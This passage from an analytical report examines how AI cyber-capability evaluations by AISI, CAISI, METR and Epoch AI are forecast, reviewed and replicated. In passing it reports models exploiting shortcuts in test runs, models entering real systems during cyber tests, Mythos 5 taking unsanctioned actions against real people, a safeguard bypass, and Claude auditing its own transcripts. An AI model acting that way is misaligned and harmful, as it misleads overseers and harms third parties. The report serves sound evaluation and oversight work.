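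AISI's warning not to read too much into the model's failure on Cooling Tower, the industrial range, was sounder. A newer checkpoint completed that range the next month, so anyone who had reported in April that Mythos Preview couldn't attack industrial systems would soon have had to correct that.

### Did AISI expect too little?

A claim that fits the current evidence can still leave readers unprepared for results that arrive a month later. De Zoete wrote of Zero Energy, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI's staff underestimated the next models even though they had designed the network and seen the full results of earlier models.

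AISI's repeated upward revisions are stronger evidence of bad forecasting than a single surprise would be. A good forecaster should expect to revise upwards about as often as downwards, because the forecast should already include any predictable change. If both directions were equally likely, the chance of even four upward revisions in a row would be 1 in 16. A forecaster who keeps revising in the same direction should make a larger correction.

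The long building time explains part of the problem. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it slightly more than doubles in the five months that AISI took to build Zero Energy. A range twice as hard as anything models could solve when the work began would be within their reach when it opened. To remain unsolved for another six months, it would have to be about five times as hard. At a doubling time of 2.9 months, which is roughly what AISI's results with larger token budgets imply, it would have to be about 14 times as hard. AISI now warns that new ranges may be saturated by the time they are finished.

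These figures are based on the assumption that difficulty grows in proportion to the time a person would need, which is doubtful for a network with no known solution. But they show why designers who aim slightly beyond the best current model will keep being surprised. AISI could instead design several versions of a range at once, each with more protections than the last, and open the harder ones as models solve the easier ones.

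Cautious wording has probably led readers to underestimate the danger in some cases. The caveats in a report on a successful attack mostly list reasons why a real target would be harder, so a reader may conclude that the danger is remote. Readers also tend to treat a limit as permanent when the evaluator only described one model on one date. In April, someone could reasonably have taken AISI's doubts about well-defended systems to mean that companies with good security had years to prepare. By December, two models had taken over a network that followed many good security practices, though nobody was defending it.

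But wording can't be the main cause, because AISI's own staff made the same mistake, and they didn't depend on a blog post's cautious sentences. They misjudged how fast the models would improve. Bolder descriptions of the April results would not have corrected that, and they would not have been more accurate, since nothing in the April tests showed that Mythos Preview could attack a hardened network.

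Predictions about harm have also turned out differently from predictions about ability. Martin reported that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in June that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months rather than years. By September, nobody had observed attacks rising as sharply as software patches. In November the NCSC reported a rise in attacks on familiar weaknesses. A reader who responded to AISI's forecasting errors by raising every forecast would have predicted the models' abilities more accurately but the attacks less accurately.

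Reports would be better if they kept the description of a test separate from the forecast and gave the forecast a date and a probability. The NCSC already does part of this. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from its annual review, it judged that AI was "unlikely" to change the goals of hostile actors fundamentally but "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their work. If it used these words as British intelligence assessments usually do, "unlikely" means a probability of about 25% to 35% and "highly likely" about 80% to 90%. The attacks that the NCSC reported in November fit that judgment well.

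By contrast, NCSC's *Cyber chief*, a November news release, predicts in its headline that the UK will be "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". The forecast gives a timeframe but no probability, and it doesn't specify how serious an attack would have to be. Almost any incident in which a criminal used a chatbot against a water company could be counted as proving it correct.

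With little extra work, AISI could publish its estimate, before it opens each new range, of the probability that at least one model will solve it at first use and within six months. Readers could then compare what AISI expected with what it observed. After about ten ranges, they could check whether events that AISI had called 20% likely happened about a fifth of the time or far more often.

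## How do outside reviewers check whether an evaluation supports its conclusions?

Outside reviewers read the report, examine the logs, or rebuild the test and run it again, and each approach finds different mistakes. For example, AISI disclosed that a router setting gave the models a head start on Zero Energy. If AISI had not noticed this, nobody could have found it by reading the report, but someone might have found it by examining the logs or by rebuilding the network and rerunning the test.

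| Kind of review | Mistakes it can find | Mistakes it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the public report | Conclusions that don't follow, missing thresholds, figures that don't add up | Faulty runs, results left out |
| Reading with access to unpublished material | Cheating, miscounted data, differences between private and public versions | Weak elicitation, anything the evaluator didn't hand over |
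| Repeating the test | Lucky results, faulty setups, weak elicitation | A sound test of the wrong thing |

### Scores without a threshold

In June 2025, critics argued that AI companies' reports mostly didn't explain why their results showed that the models were safe. The problem was worst for biology and cyber.

OpenAI concluded that its models lacked dangerous cyber abilities partly because they didn't succeed often enough at professional-level CTF tasks. But its Deep Research model had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI didn't say what score would indicate dangerous abilities. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4 did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on all three cyber ranges, but didn't give the scores. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of the three, so Opus 4 must have done well, yet Anthropic ruled out dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind's scores were low enough to make its conclusion plausible,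 but it didn't state a threshold either.

None of this shows that the models were dangerous. A model can solve 70% of a set of puzzles and still be of little use in a real attack. But a company that sets no threshold in advance can decide that almost any score is acceptable.

By December 2025 more companies were testing for dangerous abilities, but reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) still found the validity of the tests weak and the external reviews "far from independent". In May 2026, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommended that evaluators state which claim a test is meant to support and how they checked that the result is valid. Doing so would address part of the reviewers' criticism of companies, although the playbook's advice is for outside evaluators.

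The claims have changed more, because OpenAI now rates its strongest models Critical for cyber and no longer has to argue that their scores are low enough. The missing thresholds still matter for weaker models, especially open-weight ones, because a company can't recall those after release if it has misjudged them.

### Did Anthropic overstate what Mythos could do?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and described a leap in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many cyber benchmarks, and that its release hadn't caused a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compares Anthropic's claim with the public evidence available in June.

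Epoch AI separates two abilities that Anthropic had mentioned together: finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it, which means working out how to use the flaw to make the program do something it shouldn't. An attacker needs both, but a model can improve at one much more than at the other.

For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Combining benchmarks helps because single comparisons are often too small to show which model is better. For example, AISI's ten attempts per model on The Last Ones were too few to establish that the newer Mythos checkpoint was better than GPT-5.5.

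The sceptics were right about the evidence they saw. Some early comparisons used an older checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

Epoch AI also had to estimate the highest achievable score. The ExploitGym paper, which introduced one of the newer benchmarks, estimates that only 60–70% of the software flaws in the benchmark allow the required kind of attack. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as full marks, which turns a raw score of 50% into 77%. It reports that any cap of 50% or more would have led to similar results.

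But the index depends on the quality of the scores that go into it, and Epoch AI ran few if any of these tests itself. It read AISI's scores off published charts, and it had to leave out Mythos Preview's success on Cooling Tower because AISI hadn't published the average number of steps. One of the four benchmarks that contributed most to the jump was Anthropic's own, so someone who distrusts Anthropic would want to see the index without it.

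The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 notable organisations that had used Mythos Preview to check their software. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits for this work, so organisations were also searching much harder than before. If spending rose tenfold, a model no better than the last one could have produced May's increase.

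Two other findings suggest that older models were already good at finding flaws. AISLE, a security start-up, reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had presented. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited software library that AI tools had already scanned. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier tools had.

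Neither is conclusive. Recognising a known flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, particularly if someone has pointed the model to the right section. Finding few flaws in curl may mean that earlier tools were good, or just that few flaws were left. The best test would be to give Mythos Preview and an older model the same budget and the same version of the code, from before either had searched it, and count the confirmed flaws each one finds.

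Epoch AI rejected the claim that Mythos Preview's abilities were just hype. It concluded that the model was clearly a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them was uncertain and probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. This conclusion is about as strong as the evidence allows. It is also more useful than a yes or no, because a defender who needs to patch known flaws faster can act on the finding about exploitation without waiting for a firmer answer about discovery.

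### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the argument

METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how a review with access to unpublished material can work. They cover the risk that a model sabotages its developer's work or acts on its own goals, and the risk from models that automate research. They do not cover cyberattacks, but the same procedure would suit a cyber evaluation.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), a small METR team received a draft of the report on 11 February that included five passages Anthropic planned to remove from the public version. The team also saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and asked for clarification on more than two dozen points. METR sent Anthropic a draft of its own review on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March.

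METR published a review of each version of Anthropic's report. The second review omits two significant and six minor issues that Anthropic had addressed, plus one already resolved in private. METR recommends reading the first review, which describes the report as METR first received it. This is sensible, because the second review alone would make Anthropic's unassisted work look better than it was.

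For each of 15 claims, METR separately rated whether Anthropic had presented its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed. It found significant problems with the reasoning behind 8 of the claims, but it agreed or mostly agreed with 14 of the 15 and was uncertain about the other.

A reviewer may accept a conclusion that the evidence presented doesn't support, because the reviewer may know things the argument leaves out. METR said it would have been less confident if Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't already been public for weeks without a major incident. In another report, Anthropic relied partly on a small staff survey to argue that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR agreed in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the report's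 evidence.

Reviewers of cyber evaluations could also judge a conclusion separately from the evidence offered for it. A reviewer might be convinced by the time-horizon results that AISI is right that progress isn't slowing, and still rate Zero Energy as inadequate evidence for that conclusion. A single overall verdict would hide the difference, and the next evaluator might copy the weak argument because its conclusion turned out to be true.

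### What access reveals

METR needed access to non-public information for some of its findings. Anthropic privately told METR that one of its experiments on hidden misbehaviour had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 probably did worse on it than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected mistakes. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in the survey as a "no". Cyber evaluators must similarly decide whether to count a crashed run as a failure.

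Reviewers with access to private material can also see how a company's public wording differs from its private view. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic added that a factor of 2 seemed plausible, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. The public sentence was consistent with that figure, but most readers would have imagined a speed-up well below 2.

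Reading the runs can change a result even more. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after people checked the successful runs and found that the model had exploited shortcuts in some of them. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the difference equals about five months of progress.

Even preparing for a review can reveal mistakes. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 cyber test runs and found three incidents in which its models entered real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff assembling transcripts for METR found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts the scan had missed. It dated from January, three months before the earliest of the others. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.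 But Claude did the second stage of that search, so it could have missed misbehaviour that Claude doesn't recognise as such.

An earlier METR review did cover cyber. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI tried to train one of them to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cyber. Repeating that training would have been expensive, so OpenAI asked outsiders to check its methods and results instead. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, limited to changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. OpenAI counted nine of them as adopted.

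METR considered six recommendations urgent and found that OpenAI had carried out five. One of the five was to show how biology and cyber scores changed with more compute, which OpenAI did for only one evaluation. OpenAI had not carried out the sixth, which was to publish clear criteria for rating a model "High". Critics had pointed out in June that these criteria were missing. OpenAI replied that it uses a holistic process, and later said that it had internal thresholds for biology but didn't share them. So METR could improve the tests but couldn't check how OpenAI got from the results to a rating.

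### Who controls what a reviewer can publish?

Reviewers with access usually have to accept limits on what they publish. Anthropic could veto METR's sabotage review or remove sensitive details from it, but the only change it required was to the wording of one minor issue. It had the same rights over Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and removed nothing.

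In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access like an employee's. For the assessment that followed, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. Redaction increased along with access, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, including in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), where it agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

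That conclusion was less reassuring than Anthropic's, which is some evidence that METR can speak freely. But readers have to trust METR's judgment on the evidence they can't see. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outsiders can't yet "verify" or "audit" much, because companies don't make standard claims that a reviewer could clearly confirm or refute. This is less of a problem in cyber than in most areas, because an auditor could use the logs to check a claim such as "The model took control of this network in 12 of 12 runs."

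Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company employees, and has only the authority that Anthropic allows it. The last point is the most serious, because a company can end METR's access if it dislikes the findings, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. This makes METR a poor substitute for a regulator, but its reviews are still useful because a reviewer with no power to stop anything can tell the public that an argument is inadequate, as METR did.

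METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations. METR did three of them without company involvement, all on Chinese models. Outside review of the leading American models therefore depends much more on the companies' consent.

### When two evaluators test the same model

Repeating a test can expose weak elicitation that a reviewer may miss even with access to every log. Meta once relied on its own cyber tests to rule out dangerous abilities in a model. When other researchers repeated some of those tests with better elicitation, the score on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. The model still wasn't dangerous, but Meta's results didn't support that conclusion.

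Few of the government evaluators' comparisons are repetitions in this sense. For their joint reports in 2024, US AISI and its British counterpart tested the same models on different tasks. Each institute's results could show that the other's overall findings were plausible, but would not have revealed a fault in the other's setup.

Different tests can support a conclusion when they lead to the same answer. AISI and CAISI used mostly different tasks, and both found that GLM-5.2's cyber ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6. Their joint test of Kimi K3 provides less of this support because the institutes issued a single set of findings.

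When evaluators reach different answers, it is harder to know why. AISI and Irregular seem to disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra can defeat hardened targets. Irregular's hardest challenges required the model to defeat single, well-protected products, whereas a network has many combinations of settings and accounts to exploit. That could explain the disagreement, but nobody can be sure until one evaluator runs the other's test.

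Evaluators can also reach different results because their scaffolds differ. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its cyber ranges when the scaffold condensed earlier parts of a long run to keep the important context. If one evaluator used this feature and another didn't, they could report different abilities for the same model on the same range.

Repeating Zero Energy with another 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $2,000. AISI's model succeeded in all 12 runs, and a second team's result would be significantly different only if the model succeeded in 7 or fewer of 12. A repeat would therefore detect a serious fault but not a small one. The main obstacles are getting access to the private range and to a version of the model without safeguards.

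### Does testing the model miss the system?

Repeating a test perfectly would still not reveal a problem with what it measures. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) argues that cyber ability belongs to the model, its scaffold and the test procedure together, and that evaluators and governments wrongly credit it to the model alone.

The main example is a very small language model inside a system that also contained conventional tools for analysing software. The system found all nine flaws that the researchers had planted in a small program. Without the system's handmade parts, the model pointed to the right line of code for only two of the nine flaws and couldn't trigger any of them, so a report crediting the model with all nine would have been badly wrong.

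The researchers concede that they refined the system on those same nine flaws, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would perform on other software. They rely instead on the gap between the two results. But that gap comes from an extreme case, because the system's conventional parts found everything the model found, and it might have scored nine out of nine without a language model. AISI's simple scaffolds, by contrast, don't contain tools that solve the task by themselves.

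They cite a result from other researchers that is more relevant to current models. The same model's success rate on an 89-task benchmark ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the scaffold. That is a 16-fold difference in odds, or about 480 points on CAISI's scale, which is slightly more than the gap between DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5. The tasks weren't specifically about cybersecurity, and the range includes poor scaffolds that a capable attacker wouldn't choose.

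In a second experiment, Riegler and colleagues examined tests of safeguards. They made 225 automated attempts to get harmful answers from each of two older models. An AI judge rated Claude Sonnet 4 as compromised in 40% of the attempts, but a person who read those answers found nothing harmful that anyone could act on. For GPT-4o, the AI judge's figure was 61% and the human reviewer's was 46%. Only one person reviewed the answers, and they kept no record of individual decisions, though three automated graders using a stricter rubric also found GPT-4o much worse. A government that looked only at the AI judge's scores would think the two models had similar problems.

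The argument matters because governments restrict access to models. In June 2026 a US directive cut off foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reportedly after someone got past the safeguards by asking a model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws. Riegler and colleagues point out that there was no agreed way to measure what the bypass added to what attackers could already do.

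One objection they consider is that restricting a model gives defenders time even if it doesn't stop the ability from spreading. They accept this but think it gives less time than governments assume, since GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's results on some AISI tests within weeks. Another is that most attackers lack the skill to build a good scaffold. They accept this too, but reply that the policies are aimed at states and organised criminals, who have the skill, and that anyone can use a scaffold once it is published. A third is that attackers won't obey a duty to assess their systems. They answer that the duty is meant for evaluators and companies that report or rely on capability figures.

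The stronger reply is that for some tasks the result depends on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while both Astra models almost always did. A better scaffold might have helped Sol, but AISI didn't need one for the Astra models. Riegler and colleagues never varied the size of their model, and they don't claim that systems matter more than models. Their evidence supports only the narrower request that evaluators report how much each part of a system contributes. Testing two models with the same two scaffolds would take four sets of runs instead of two, and would show whether a new model is better in general or only with one scaffold.

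### Who reviews the government evaluators?

AISI's and CAISI's evaluations get several kinds of outside scrutiny. The closest look at AISI's runs came after the July incident in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI published its own account, and in October Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) re-examined the transcripts of all nine runs in which the model had taken such actions.

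Anthropic had an interest in blaming AISI's test, and AISI in blaming the model, so their admissions are more convincing than their criticisms. AISI conceded that it had been slow to reconsider internet access, and Anthropic conceded that its model had gone beyond the intended scope. But both were asking why the model misbehaved, which is a separate question from whether AISI's tests support its conclusions about capabilities.

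Other researchers often use AISI's results without checking them. Epoch AI put them into its index. Riegler and colleagues write that AISI corroborated Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Their evidence is that the model completed The Last Ones, a range whose weaknesses AISI had planted. Completing it is good evidence that the model can carry out a long attack, but almost no evidence that it can find unknown flaws in Windows or a browser.

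A reviewer with access could also settle questions that readers can't, such as why AISI published two different expert-level scores for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5's score of 71.4% falls between them, so the answer could show which model did better.

CAISI's judgments can have even more immediate effects. The US government lifted its June directive after CAISI researchers had tested Anthropic's safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong", subject to conditions. To check that judgment, an outside reviewer would need to know how many attacks the researchers tried, how long they spent, how skilled they were and what they would have counted as a failure.

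Both institutes could adapt METR's procedure. A reviewer could receive the unpublished results, ask questions, rate each conclusion separately on how well the evidence supports it and how much the reviewer agrees with it, and publish reviews of the draft and the final report. The reviewer could check a random sample of runs instead of reading them all. AISI's comparison of open and closed models used 350 runs per model. A reviewer who checked 60 of a model's runs at random and found no scoring errors could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of that model's runs contained one.

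METR has the experience to act as an outside reviewer, but it is a partner of AISI and runs its own tests on AISI's software, so it might share some of AISI's blind spots. A university group without those ties would be more independent, though it would need security clearance for some of the material and at least one member who has defended a real network.
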